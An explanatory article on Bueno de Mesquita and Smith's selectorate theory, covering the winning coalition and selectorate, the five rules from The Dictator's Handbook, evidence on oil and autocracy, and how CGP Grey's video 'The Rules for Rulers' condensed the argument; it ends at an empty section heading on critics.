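# The Dictator's Handbook and "Rules for Rulers": selectorate theory in popular form and in the AI debate

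## What do the rules for rulers say, and what theory do they come from?

According to selectorate theory, a leader's behaviour depends mostly on how many supporters the leader needs to stay in office and how many people could take those supporters' places. Four political scientists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, developed the theory in journal articles and then in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), an academic book that relies heavily on game theory and statistics. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, both at New York University, retold it for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), which drops the equations and adds five rules for staying in power. A second edition followed in 2022. By then, many more people had encountered the argument through "The Rules for Rulers", a 2016 video by the YouTube educator CGP Grey. Writers on AI risk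 now draw on both the book and the video.

*Holding On To Power* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2024), an extract from the revised edition, begins by arguing that no one rules alone. It tests this claim on Louis XIV of France, the usual example of an absolute king. When Louis took charge of the government in 1661, the state was nearly bankrupt. The extract treats this as a political danger more than a financial one, because a king who cannot pay the nobles and generals around him gives them a reason to look for another king. Louis responded by widening the pool of people who could serve him. He opened the officer ranks to men from outside the old military nobility and raised a new class of aristocrats who owed him their position. He still relied on a small circle, but its members could now see how many others could replace them. He died in office in 1715, after 72 years as king.

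### Two numbers

The selectorate (size S) is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (size W) is the group of supporters a leader must keep to stay in office. The definition in *The Logic of Political Survival* also makes members of the selectorate the only people eligible for the private favours a leader hands out. So the selectorate is also the pool from which any leader, present or future, draws a coalition.

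In the United States, S is everyone eligible to vote, and W is the smallest number of votes that wins the Electoral College if they fall in the right states. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011), in a talk on *The Dictator's Handbook* at the Carnegie Council, put W at about 35 million. The Soviet Union also had a very large S, since every adult could vote, but its W was small because a small group inside the Communist Party decided who led. In Saudi Arabia both numbers are small. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith prefer these combinations to the usual labels. What most people call a dictatorship has a small W and a large S, a monarchy or military junta has a small W and a small S, and in a democracy both are large, with gradations in between.

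The popular book gives the groups friendlier names and adds one. The "interchangeables" are the nominal selectorate, everyone with a legal say in choosing the leader. The "influentials" are the real selectorate, the people who actually choose the leader, such as the voting members of the Communist Party in China. The "essentials" are the winning coalition. The mathematics uses only W and S, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) left out the influentials when they summarised the theory in *#DevTalks*, a seminar at Harvard.

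### Why coalition size decides policy

A leader can reward supporters with private goods or public goods. Private goods benefit only the people who receive them, such as cash, posts, contracts and the freedom to take bribes. Public goods, such as roads, courts and public health, benefit everyone.

Suppose a leader has 100 in the treasury and a coalition of W supporters. The leader can divide the money among them, giving each 100/W, or spend it on a public good, such as a road, worth 1 to every person in the country. With 10 supporters, each would get 10 in cash and prefer that to the road. With 100 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. With 1,000 supporters, each would get only 0.1 in cash, so the road is worth ten times as much to them. The leader is no kinder than before but now has too many supporters to bribe, so people outside the coalition get the road too.

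*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), the journal version of the model, uses an example with a pool of $1,000 and a public good worth $20 to each person. With 50 supporters, an equal share of the pool is worth as much to each supporter as the public good. In the full model, the leader buys some of each kind of good, up to the point where the last dollar spent on either pleases a supporter equally. Giving each of W supporters one more unit of private goods costs W units, so private goods become more expensive as the coalition grows, and the leader moves the budget towards public goods gradually rather than all at once.

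### The loyalty effect

How much of the treasury the leader must spend depends on what a rival can offer, and the incumbent has a large advantage. A rival can credibly promise the entire treasury to the people who bring him to power, because they collect at once. They have much less reason to believe that he will keep them on afterwards. In the 2002 model, a new leader learns only after taking office which members of the selectorate are naturally attached to him, and he then fills his coalition with those people. A defector's chance of being among them is W/S. The Dictator's Handbook gives the example of Fidel Castro, who appointed 21 ministers in January 1959. Twelve had resigned or lost their posts by the end of that year, and Castro removed four more in 1960.

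Now put numbers on it. The treasury takes in 100 every year, W is 10, all rewards are private, and supporters value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The rival offers each defector 100/10 = 10, once. After that he pays the same yearly rate as the incumbent does, but a defector receives it only with probability W/S. The incumbent's supporters receive it every year for certain. The lowest yearly rate that keeps a supporter loyal is

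10(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9·W/S)

and the results for three sizes of selectorate are as follows.

| S | Chance that a rival keeps a defector | Yearly pay per supporter | Total the leader pays | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (S = W) | 100% | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | about 1.8 | about 18 | about 82 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 1 | about 10 | about 90 |

With S = 20, a supporter who stays loyal gets 1.8 a year, a stream worth about 18 today. One who defects gets 10 at once plus an even chance of 1.8 a year from then on, which adds about 8. The two options are worth about the same, so 1.8 a year is just enough to keep the supporter loyal. With S = 1,000, a defector can expect almost no later income, so about 1 a year is enough. If S = W, any leader needs the whole selectorate, so a defector risks nothing and the incumbent has to match the rival's offer in full. This is the loyalty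 effect: the smaller W is relative to S, the more a supporter risks by defecting and the less the leader must pay for loyalty.

The example simplifies the central equation of the 2002 article by leaving out public goods and personal attachments and counting every unit of money as worth the same as the last. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive that equation only for coalitions of up to about half the selectorate, so the S = W row is best read as a limiting case. With private goods alone, the total bill depends only on the ratio W/S. In the full model, a larger coalition also raises the price of loyalty by bringing more public goods, which people outside the coalition enjoy too, so members lose less if they are dropped.

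The authors draw an odd conclusion from the equation, that a leader can pay patient supporters less. If supporters value next year's income at only half of this year's, the leader's bill at S = 20 rises from 18 to about 67, because the rival's lump sum now matters more to them than the years of exclusion that may follow.

No leader is ever overthrown in this model, because the incumbent can always match the rival and always does. The claim that leaders with a small W and a large S last longest is therefore an added guess, and the article labels it as one. The reasoning is that a leader who keeps 82 or 90 of every 100 has reserves to spend on supporters in a crisis. The model also doesn't determine what the leader does with that surplus in quiet years, so a small coalition allows a ruler to govern badly but doesn't require it. Many rulers bank the surplus abroad, but Lee Kuan Yew spent it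 on successful public works in Singapore, and Kwame Nkrumah spent it on an industrial programme in Ghana that failed.

Leaders always prefer a smaller W, and people outside the coalition always prefer a larger one. Supporters' welfare first falls as W grows and later rises, because a bigger coalition splits the private goods among more people but also forces the leader to spend more in total. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compare the curve to the Nike logo. Past its low point there is a level of W above which supporters gain more from widening the coalition than from shrinking it, and by their estimates no country above that level has had a successful coup or revolution. For this reason, they argue in a chapter added to the second edition that democracy is not fragile.

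### The five rules

The rules turn these results into advice for a ruler. The order is the authors' own.

1. Keep the winning coalition as small as possible. This is W, and the model case is North Korea. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reported that when they asked who really mattered there under Kim Jong-il, people argued over whether the answer was seven individuals or eight.

2. Keep the nominal selectorate as large as possible. This is S, and it explains why dictators bother with staged elections. Lenin gave every adult in Russia a vote in contests whose outcome the party already knew. On the authors' reading the gain was a vast supply of possible replacements, which insiders could see as well as he could.

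3. Control the flow of revenue. This concerns the treasury, the 100 in the example. A ruler does better by deciding who eats than by letting people feed themselves from a bigger pie. The book's case is Asif Ali Zardari, president of a very poor Pakistan, whose fortune some estimates put at up to $4 billion. Smith adds a limit, which is to stop taxing just before people stop working, though rulers who live on aid or natural resources can worry about it less.

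4. Pay key supporters just enough to keep them loyal. This is the 1.8 in the example, and not a penny more. Robert Mugabe ran Zimbabwe's economy into the ground, but through cholera, drought and famine the senior army officers always got their pay.

5. Don't take money out of supporters' pockets to make the people's lives better. This is W again, seen from the side of the people it leaves out. After Cyclone Nargis killed at least 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, General Than Shwe let his military backers sell the food aid on the black market. He kept his post. Julius Caesar, in Smith's telling, tried to lighten the people's burdens at the expense of friends who held their debts, and the friends killed him.

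Following the fifth rule leads to cruelty when the winning coalition (W) has eight members. But if W is in the tens of millions, the supporters themselves want courts and hospitals, so a leader who cuts those to enrich a few friends breaks the rule.

### Presidents, company boards and FIFA

Because W and S are only sizes, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith apply the theory to democracies as well as dictatorships. An American president needs far more supporters than Kim Jong-il did, but wants the same thing from them. The two find examples of all five rules in American politics. Legislators redraw electoral districts to shrink the number of voters they depend on (rule 1), and some parties favour immigration because it adds interchangeables (rule 2). Fights over the tax code are fights over revenue (rule 3). Democrats spend on welfare to reward their essentials (rule 4), and Republicans resist national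 health care because their own voters would pay for it (rule 5).

This is the loosest part of the argument. Nearly any policy benefits somebody who votes for the party behind it, so it is hard to name anything an American politician could do that would count against the theory. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, had a similar worry about the 2003 book. He found its analysis persuasive overall, but thought it sometimes fitted history to the model after the fact when it should have deduced conclusions from the model.

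The theory fits companies more closely, because one can count the people who matter. A large listed company has millions of shareholders but usually no more than 10 to 15 essentials, who are the board and a few senior managers. Its private goods are salaries and stock options, and its public goods are dividends and a rising share price. *The Dictator's Handbook* argues that banks taxpayers had just rescued kept paying large bonuses because the bonuses went to the people who could remove the chief executive, which taxpayers could not do.

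The longest company case in *The Dictator's Handbook* is Hewlett-Packard. Carly Fiorina became chief executive in 1999 with a board of 14 that she had not chosen, and within two years she had cut it to 10, as rule 1 advises. The board still removed her in 2005. The book points out that the founders' families owned so much stock that the share price mattered more to them than any favour Fiorina could offer, and the price had fallen from about $53 before her appointment to about $20. Her survival therefore depended on what the board members wanted as well as how many of them there were.

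Smith's favourite example is FIFA, the governing body of world football. In 2011 a country needed 12 votes on its executive committee to host a World Cup with a budget of around $4 billion, and Smith, citing a BBC investigation, put the going bribe at about $800,000 a vote. Winning over the International Olympic Committee took about 55 votes, at about $200,000 each. At those prices a World Cup would cost $9.6 million in bribes and an Olympics $11 million, roughly as expected if bidders divide a similar pot by W, the number of votes they need. Two reported prices prove very little, but Smith's remedy relies on the same division. He would have many more people vote on the host, perhaps 600 or all the medallists from the last Games, so that good stadiums become a cheaper way to win them over than cash.

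### What reviewers objected to

Theodore McLauchlin of the University of Montreal, reviewing the popular book in *International Journal* in 2012, called it a serviceable introduction but complained that it never properly defines the winning coalition or the selectorate. The authors' own figures for North Korea support his complaint, because they differ widely, from seven or eight essentials in the 2011 talk to perhaps a couple of hundred in the revised edition. The difference hardly matters for the loyalty effect, since either number is tiny next to the country's adult population, but it matters a lot for policy. In the treasury example above, a leader with eight essentials pays them in cash and a leader with two hundred builds the road.

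*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on how well selectorate theory works for autocracies, argues that the theory's concepts are of doubtful use where no formal institutions govern how power changes hands. One can work out the size of the winning coalition (W) in the United States from the Electoral College rules, but regimes like North Korea's, for which *The Dictator's Handbook* was written, have no comparable rules.

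Other reviewers minded the tone. Martin Patriquin joked in *Maclean's* that the book should come with a money-back guarantee of cynicism. Ed Howker wrote in *The Guardian* that it made him flinch more than once, though he was glad to have the evidence. He also objected that it assumes all politicians act rationally.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have a decent answer on motives. They accept that leaders care about policy, but argue that leaders can't carry out any policy after losing office. They also describe a student who set out to refute them by finding leaders who had given up power freely. Out of many hundreds, he found four, two of whom had moved on to grander jobs. He counted anyone who expected to lose the next election as forced out, which helps the theory. They also cite Leopold II, who depended on a fairly broad coalition as king of Belgium and backed laws against child labour there.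 In the Congo, which he ruled as a private possession, he depended on a small armed force, and his agents killed and maimed on a vast scale for ivory and rubber. Bueno de Mesquita's reply to those who attribute the difference to colonial racism is that Mobutu Sese Seko later governed the same country in much the same way.

None of this fully answers Howker's point about rationality. A ruler can want to keep power without knowing how, and Caesar is in the book because he got it wrong. If every ruler already followed the rules, there would be no coups to explain, just as there are none in the model.

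The authors accept the charge of cynicism and argue that reform has to start from how leaders really behave. In the 2011 talk, Smith gave the example of American electoral districts, which members of Congress will not agree to redraw fairly because their own seats depend on the current boundaries. He proposed passing a change that would take effect 15 years later, by which time about half of the members would have left.

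## Why would a ruler with oil neglect the people, and does the evidence agree?

A ruler who lives on taxes needs people to work, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to look after them. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that educated people who can travel and who know the market produce more than ignorant and isolated ones, so schools, roads and a fairly free flow of news raise tax revenue. But the same things help people to organise. Someone who wants to join a demonstration in the next town has to hear about it and be able to get there. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call public goods of this kind, above all a free press and freedom of assembly, "coordination goods". Taking them away makes revolt harder, but it also makes the economy less productive, which reduces tax revenue.

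A ruler with oil avoids most of that cost. The government can hire foreign companies and workers to pump the oil, then sell it abroad and use the money to pay the winning coalition, while most citizens contribute nothing. Foreign aid has the same effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call both "free resources", meaning revenue that hardly depends on whether citizens work. Smith's limit on taxation, that it must leave people able to work, therefore matters much less to such a ruler.

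In the 2011 talk, Bueno de Mesquita argued that democracies give aid to dictators to buy policies. Voters in the donor country want something from a foreign government, and a dictator can sell it cheaply because he has only a few supporters to compensate. The aid makes him dependent on the donor. Bueno de Mesquita partly explained the fall of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, this way. In early 2010 the Obama administration announced it would halve aid to Egypt. On his account, the generals saw a president in his eighties who could no longer deliver their money, and they did little to save him when crowds protested.

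### Two reasons to build a school

Suppose a state collects 100 a year, and its ruler is considering schools that would cost 5 a year and raise labour-tax revenue by a fifth. If labour taxes supply 90 of the 100, the schools bring in another 18 and leave the ruler 13 better off. If oil supplies 90 and labour taxes only 10, the schools bring in 2 and leave the ruler 3 worse off. The ruler breaks even when labour taxes supply 25. The source of the revenue therefore changes a ruler's incentive to build schools, even if both rulers are equally greedy and collect the same total. The example leaves out the risk that educated people will organise, which counts against the schools in both countries.

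If the oil state instead has a large W, the schools still lose 3, but splitting that 3 among five million voters would win nobody over, and many of those voters have children. A leader who refuses to build the schools risks losing to a rival who promises them.

A ruler can need people for revenue and for staying in office. Oil directly reduces only the need for revenue, so the argument that oil leads to neglect works only for a ruler whose winning coalition is already small or who can use the oil money to shrink it.

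### Adding a revolution to the model

In the basic model, the only threat comes from rivals inside the system. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added a revolutionary who promises to replace the system with one in which half the population belongs to the coalition. They write the government's revenue as

R + N·r·f(g)

where R is free resources, N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate and f(g) is what each person produces given the supply of public goods, g. More public goods raise output, but they also raise the chance that a revolt succeeds.

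A leader who faces a serious threat of revolt can either expand public goods until people no longer want to rebel or cut them until people can no longer organise. In the article's numerical example, which has 10,000 people, leaders with fewer than 39 supporters are safe because the discontented public can't coordinate, and leaders with more than 662 are safe because the public is fairly content. Between those sizes revolt is a real danger, and the leader does better by cutting public goods if there are fewer than 494 supporters and by expanding them if there are more. In the article's simulations, more free resources usually widen the range in which revolt is a danger and raise the number of supporters at which leaders switch from cutting to expanding.

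Oil also gives people more reason to rebel. When W is small, people outside the winning coalition get little of the oil money, and they would get far more in a democracy. A ruler with oil therefore has more to fear from the public and more means of silencing it.

In the model, such a ruler might also be able to shrink the coalition. Supporters normally oppose a purge because none of them knows who will go. But once the leader has cut public goods, they live mostly on private goods, and those who survive a purge have more to gain from it. The article's example of a purge is Saddam Hussein, who called a party meeting in July 1979, days after he became president of Iraq. He read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one by one, and armed guards led them out. The men left in the room cheered. The regime executed 22 of the 68.

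### The authors' own tests

The 2008 article tests the model on two sets of countries. For 108 nations between 1972 and 1994, it measures the freedoms that help people organise, using civil liberties scores, the number of radios, general strikes and whether the government published its tax revenue. For 134 nations between 1962 and 1999, it measures changes in coalition size. In both tests, it examines outcomes five years later and separates countries where riots, strikes and similar events had been increasing from those where they had been falling.

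Where unrest was growing and W was smallest, extra oil or aid worth 10% of GDP went with a fall in these freedoms of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Where W was largest, it made no difference. The model predicts this, but it also predicts that free resources should do no harm when there is no threat of revolt, and the results for oil don't show that. In countries where unrest was falling, the estimated damage from oil was if anything a little larger. It looks as though rulers with oil restrict the press whether or not unrest is growing.

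The effect on institutions was small. Where unrest was growing, oil exports worth 10% of GDP lowered the expected coalition score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale moves in steps of 0.25, so this is roughly equivalent to one country in twelve dropping one step.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report in a footnote to the article that health measures depend on free resources far less than press and assembly freedoms do. A healthy population is useful to a ruler who taxes it, and good health does little to help a revolt. If rulers with oil simply stopped investing in people, health should therefore suffer too. The tests are better evidence that these rulers restrict press and assembly freedoms than that they neglect people's health.

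Their follow-up study examines how long leaders stay in office. For leaders with a small W, non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP roughly halved the risk of losing office, and oil revenue of the same size cut it by about 20%. For leaders with a large W, neither helped. The evidence on aid is much weaker. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith included oil and aid together, neither had a statistically significant effect on survival in office, although in their summary they list aid among the resources that best protect a leader.

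The same study finds that mass protest tends to enlarge the coalition in countries without free resources and to shrink it in countries with plenty of them. Its examples are four African states. International lenders withdrew support from Benin and Zambia during crises, and both democratised. France kept paying the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, which survived without reform.

All these tests share a weakness, which is that nobody counted any supporters. Instead, a country gets one point if its regime is not military, one if its chief executive did not inherit the post or win it in a rigged or unopposed election, one if recruitment to that post is open, and one if its parties compete. Its score is the total divided by four. A dictator with eight essential supporters and one with two hundred can easily get the same score.

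The score also overlaps heavily with ordinary measures of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone made this objection to *The Logic of Political Survival* in 2008. The book had controlled for democracy only after removing the part that overlapped with coalition size, so any effect of the overlap was attributed to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone used a standard control instead, much of the support for the theory disappeared. Morrow and his three co-authors accepted the statistical criticism in a reply the same year. In new tests that controlled for the parts of democracy their score leaves out, they reported that coalition size still predicted most of the public and private goods they examined. The dispute matters less for the argument about oil, since oil seems to do little harm in countries at the top of the scale, whether one describes them as democracies or as having large coalitions.

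Smith described one study that did count people. Jeff Jensen, a former student at New York University, worked out how many people it took to win the legislature in each of the 13 American states just after independence. The share ranged from about 1% to about 10%. The states with larger coalitions built canals and railways earlier, had better schools and attracted more migrants. But slavery and property rules helped make the coalitions small, and either could also have held back development in other ways.

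More recent work focuses on why institutions change. Alastair Smith and a co-author (2022) tested how governments become more or less accountable depending on whether their leaders expect a mass uprising or a coup.

### Is there a resource curse?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith offer their model as an explanation of the resource curse, the disputed finding that states living on oil or minerals tend to be less democratic and to serve their people worse. Haber and Menaldo made the best-known challenge to the claim about democracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil states might be undemocratic for older reasons unrelated to oil, so comparing them with other countries proves little. Instead, they used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight became less democratic as resource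 income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil, because no country produced any before 1860 and as late as 1949 only four produced a significant amount per person. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

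The political difference appears soon afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more. Haber and Menaldo missed this difference partly because they had no control group.

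Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, and their result fits the theory well. If oil leads to dictatorship because the revenue lets rulers do without taxpayers, the trouble should start when rulers gain control of that revenue, and that is roughly when it started. Ownership should not have mattered if the oil fields themselves were the cause. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause, and the effect is modest. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation over time in the democracy scores of oil-producing countries after 1984. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the wider literature, Ross (2013) concludes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

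Asked about Russia in the 2011 talk, Smith named the oil price as the best guide to whether the country would democratise. If the price collapsed, he said, Vladimir Putin would have to get people working by lowering taxes and reducing corruption, which would put him in political danger. Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to about $30 in early 2016, and Russia did not democratise. This is only weak evidence against the prediction because, as Andersen and Ross note, most oil states keep reserve funds that carry them through bad years, and political institutions tend to change over decades.

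### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

The resource-curse debate is mostly about democracy, but the argument that a ruler with oil needs no taxpayers also applies to schools and hospitals, where the evidence is much more mixed. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and between 1995 and 2014 both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

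Equatorial Guinea fits the theory closely, because the president's small entourage controls the oil money and most people live in abject poverty. Oman doesn't fit, because Sultan Qaboos built schools even though he had oil and no election to win. Under the theory, he should have had little reason to build them.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil provide welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman faced an organised movement in the 1960s and 1970s that wanted to overthrow the regime, and its rulers used welfare to win the population away from it. A ruler with oil can pay for both soldiers and clinics, while a poor ruler often has to choose. Eibl and Hertog then tested this explanation on countries around the world. Over the 15 years after facing such a movement, oil states had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher than oil states that had not faced one. Separatist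 movements had no such effect, perhaps because national welfare services are unlikely to win over a region that wants its own state.

This can be reconciled with the 2008 model, in which a threatened ruler with oil cuts public goods. The model treats all public goods as one quantity, but real rulers can choose among them, for example by building hospitals while censoring newspapers. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil to make this kind of choice, because they give up less by providing welfare than by sharing power. The footnote about health in the 2008 article is consistent with this, as is Brock Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), which studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. Incomes and education rose in these countries and infant mortality fell, while their democratic institutions got worse.

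Schools are a difficult case because they help people to organise as well as to work. In the 2011 talk, Bueno de Mesquita described Muammar Gaddafi as a ruler who was too good to his people. With oil and foreign workers, Libya did not need educated Libyans, yet they averaged two more years of schooling than people in any neighbouring country. Gaddafi also loosened controls on the press and reduced torture. Bueno de Mesquita thought Gaddafi would still have been in power if he had done none of this. That may be sound advice to a dictator, but it weakens the theory as a description of how dictators behave, since Gaddafi is another ruler with oil who did not neglect schools. Qaboos educated his people too, and he ruled until he died in 2020. Eibl and Hertog cite research suggesting that governments can use schools to teach obedience, which may partly explain why these rulers provided them.

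Norway and Botswana are the usual examples of countries that did well out of their resources. Van der Ploeg's *Natural Resources* (2011) treats the contrast between them and the countries that did badly as the key question for the field. According to selectorate theory, Norway did well because it was already a democracy when it found oil, so its leaders had to spend the money on things that millions of voters wanted.

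Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether earlier democracy protects a country in this way. They compared each of 12 countries where oil discoveries had peaked with a weighted blend of countries without such a peak. Each blend had closely matched its country before the peak. Afterwards, democracy was on average 8% lower in the 12 countries than in the blends. India and Colombia, which were highly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change. Gabon also escaped harm, but it was going through political reforms at the time.

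Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule. Masi and Ricciuti also propose a different mechanism, in which rulers shut out competitors because they expect the oil to run short. Norway still taxes its people's work heavily, so it doesn't show what happens when a government needs their votes but not their taxes.

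## What did CGP Grey's video keep from the book, and what did it leave out?

CGP Grey's "The Rules for Rulers", released in October 2016, is an animated lesson in which a narrator teaches the viewer how to win and keep power. Boing Boing shared it on 24 October in *This 20-minute explainer video lays down three rules for becoming a dictator* (2016). In Grey and Hurley's *The Rules for Rulers* (2016), an episode of the podcast *Cortex*, Grey described the narrator as someone instructing an apprentice and compared the tone to C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters*, in which a senior demon advises a junior one.

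The narrator begins by asking why powerful people behave in such selfish and short-sighted ways, and whether they can all be stupid. His answer starts where Bueno de Mesquita and Smith start, with the claim that no one rules alone. A king can only get others to act for him, and the people he needs are his "keys to power". *The Rules For Rulers* (2019), a post on the blog Decoherency, reprints much of the script, including its three rules:

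1. Get the key supporters on your side.
2. Control the treasure.
3. Minimise key supporters.

The treasure that pays the keys also attracts rivals. If a ruler spends money on roads, universities and hospitals, a rival can promise that money to the keys if they change sides. Each key has the same problem one level down, with rivals to watch and followers to pay. A ruler should drop any key who is no longer needed, including comrades from the revolution, because keeping power takes different people from winning it. Castro's first cabinet would be a good example.

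No one can buy off millions of voters one at a time, so the narrator recommends that rulers in a democracy think in blocs, such as the elderly, homeowners, business owners or the poor, and reward each bloc. A ruler can ignore young people who don't vote, however many there are. A ruler can also cut the number of voters who matter by changing the voting system, redrawing district boundaries or complicating the rules of party primaries. The narrator says a ruler has won when re-election rates are very high and approval ratings are very low.

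Near the end, the narrator extends the rules to deans, mayors, chief executives and the chair of the smallest homeowners' association. He says that no one can escape structures of power, and that anyone who wants to change things has to accept a "zeroth rule": "Without power you can affect nothing."

### Productive citizens and gold mines

Grey explains good government mainly by where a country's money comes from. Dictators take a large share of what poor citizens produce. Democratic leaders can take a smaller share and still do well, because educated and free citizens produce much more. Those leaders build universities, hospitals and roads partly to raise that output, and these also happen to improve people's lives. Power therefore spreads "the more the wealth of a nation comes from the productive citizens", as the Decoherency post transcribes it.

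The worst dictatorships, on this account, depend on gold, oil or diamonds, since a mine can make a ruler rich even if the people working it are dying slaves. A small group also has more reason to gamble on a coup in a democracy that becomes very poor or finds "a resource that dwarfs the productivity of the citizens".

Grey explains universities and hospitals in terms of revenue, which is a different emphasis from the book's. In selectorate theory, a leader with many supporters has a reason to build a road even if it never raises any tax, because it is the cheapest way to please them all. Bueno de Mesquita explains democratic policy entirely in this way in *The Five Rules of Power Politics*, a short filmed lecture. Grey keeps the point that no one can bribe every voter, but he uses it to introduce voting blocs.

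The two explanations predict different outcomes when a democracy strikes oil. Leaders who built hospitals to raise tax revenue can let them decay once the oil money arrives, but leaders who built them to please millions of voters still have to run them. The evidence favours the second explanation, at least in established democracies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own tests found little harm from oil in countries with the largest coalitions, so Grey's warning applies better to shaky democracies than to secure ones.

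### From 15,000 words to 3,000

Grey's video began as a script about everything wrong with the machinery of US government, which he didn't finish in time for the 2012 American election. He kept reading about the subject and came across *The Dictator's Handbook* about two years before the video appeared. It organised ideas he already had. Each new draft had less about the United States and more about the structure of politics, until he decided simply to explain the book. He says the advice on reducing the number of voters is all that remains of the American script.

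The first drafts of Grey's script ran to 15,000 words, which would have taken an hour and 20 minutes to read aloud. The final version has about 3,000. Grey spent about two months on it, doing almost no other work, and called it the hardest thing he had ever written. He thought releasing its three parts (on dictatorships, democracies, and taxes and revolts) as separate videos would have tripled the profit, but he kept them together because he thought they made one argument.

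One thing Grey cut was how easily a ruler can replace the keys. In the *Cortex* episode he said that whenever he tried to explain this idea, he could see people stop paying attention, and he called it "the moment when I lose you". He also cut the section on companies, because he couldn't explain them without this idea. A chief executive can do more or less as he likes if he can replace the board, but otherwise the board controls him. Grey's example was Steve Jobs, who supposedly insisted on filling Apple's board with his own people before he would return, though Grey admitted he had never checked the story.

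So Grey understood replaceability and left it out for the sake of his audience. That may well have been the right decision for teaching, though replaceability is half of the theory.

### Five rules become three

| Rule in *The Dictator's Handbook* | What became of it in the video |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the winning coalition small | Rule 3, minimise key supporters |
| 2. Keep the nominal selectorate large | Missing |
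| 3. Control the flow of revenue | Rule 2, control the treasure |
| 4. Pay key supporters just enough | Partly in rules 1 and 2, which tell the ruler to pay the keys but not how little will do |
| 5. Don't take from supporters to help the people | No rule of its own, but it is the narrator's main warning about treasure |

The video's keys to power are roughly the book's winning coalition (W). Its three rules leave out the selectorate (S), the pool from which replacements come, and without S there is no loyalty effect. In the earlier example, a ruler with ten supporters keeps nothing if the selectorate is 10 and about 90 of every 100 if it is 1,000, but the two cases are identical under the video's rules.

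The video includes part of the reasoning behind the loyalty effect. The narrator tells a new ruler to get rid of people who helped him to power, which is the danger a defector faces in selectorate theory. The video leaves out how this danger affects how much a ruler must pay supporters to stay loyal.

Because the video counts only the keys, it also differs from the book on which rulers are secure. Grey's narrator warns that the more key supporters a ruler has, the shorter the reign will be on average. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that leaders survive best when the coalition is small relative to the selectorate. Under their theory, the leader of a junta of ten officers who can be replaced only from among themselves should be much less safe than the leader of a party state with ten essential members and millions of possible recruits. The video gives no reason to expect this difference, since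 both leaders have ten key supporters.

Without S, staged elections are also hard to explain. If a dictator only wants to pay a few keys and have as few of them as possible, a national vote whose winner everyone knows in advance seems pointless. With S in the theory, the vote is useful, as it was for Lenin, because it reminds insiders how easily the ruler could replace them. Bueno de Mesquita dismisses the usual explanation, that elections make the regime look legitimate, as "a very silly idea", because people already know the result.

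The cut also makes benevolent dictators harder to understand. Grey's narrator acknowledges that they can spend their own share on the citizens after rewarding the keys, but he doesn't say how large that share might be. In the theory, it can be most of the treasury if W is small and S is large, so the ruler's beliefs about economics matter a great deal. Bueno de Mesquita's examples are Deng Xiaoping, who had good ideas about building an economy, and Mao Zedong, who seems to have wanted to improve people's lives but made them worse.

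The video's omission of "just enough" from rule 4 matters less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate what a leader needs to pay supporters and treat paying more or less than that as a warning. Underpaid supporters may defect, and overpaid ones should worry that the leader may be planning a purge. Projecting from 2019 data, they found that Russia was overpaying in 2021. They also found that leaders can pay less the longer they last, because supporters who have survived several rounds of dismissals become more confident of keeping their places. However, overpayment is only a weak sign of a purge, because it can also come before a leader widens the coalition, which is nearly the opposite.

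### How far it spread

Grey recommended the book at the end of the video, in an advertisement for Audible, the audiobook company. He was curious whether this would affect sales, so he took a screenshot of the book's Amazon ranking beforehand, when it was around 50,000th. He had hoped it would rise to about 40,000th, and it reached 19th. The publisher then wrote to him that every copy had sold and that it was printing more. The video had passed two million views by the time he and Hurley recorded their episode, around the end of October.

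The publisher soon used the video to advertise *The Dictator's Handbook*, citing more than 3 million views in an early blurb and more than 15 million on the page for the 2022 edition. That edition added a chapter on the rise of illiberalism. In 2021, Netflix released *How to Become a Tyrant*, a documentary series that draws partly on the book.

### What critics objected to

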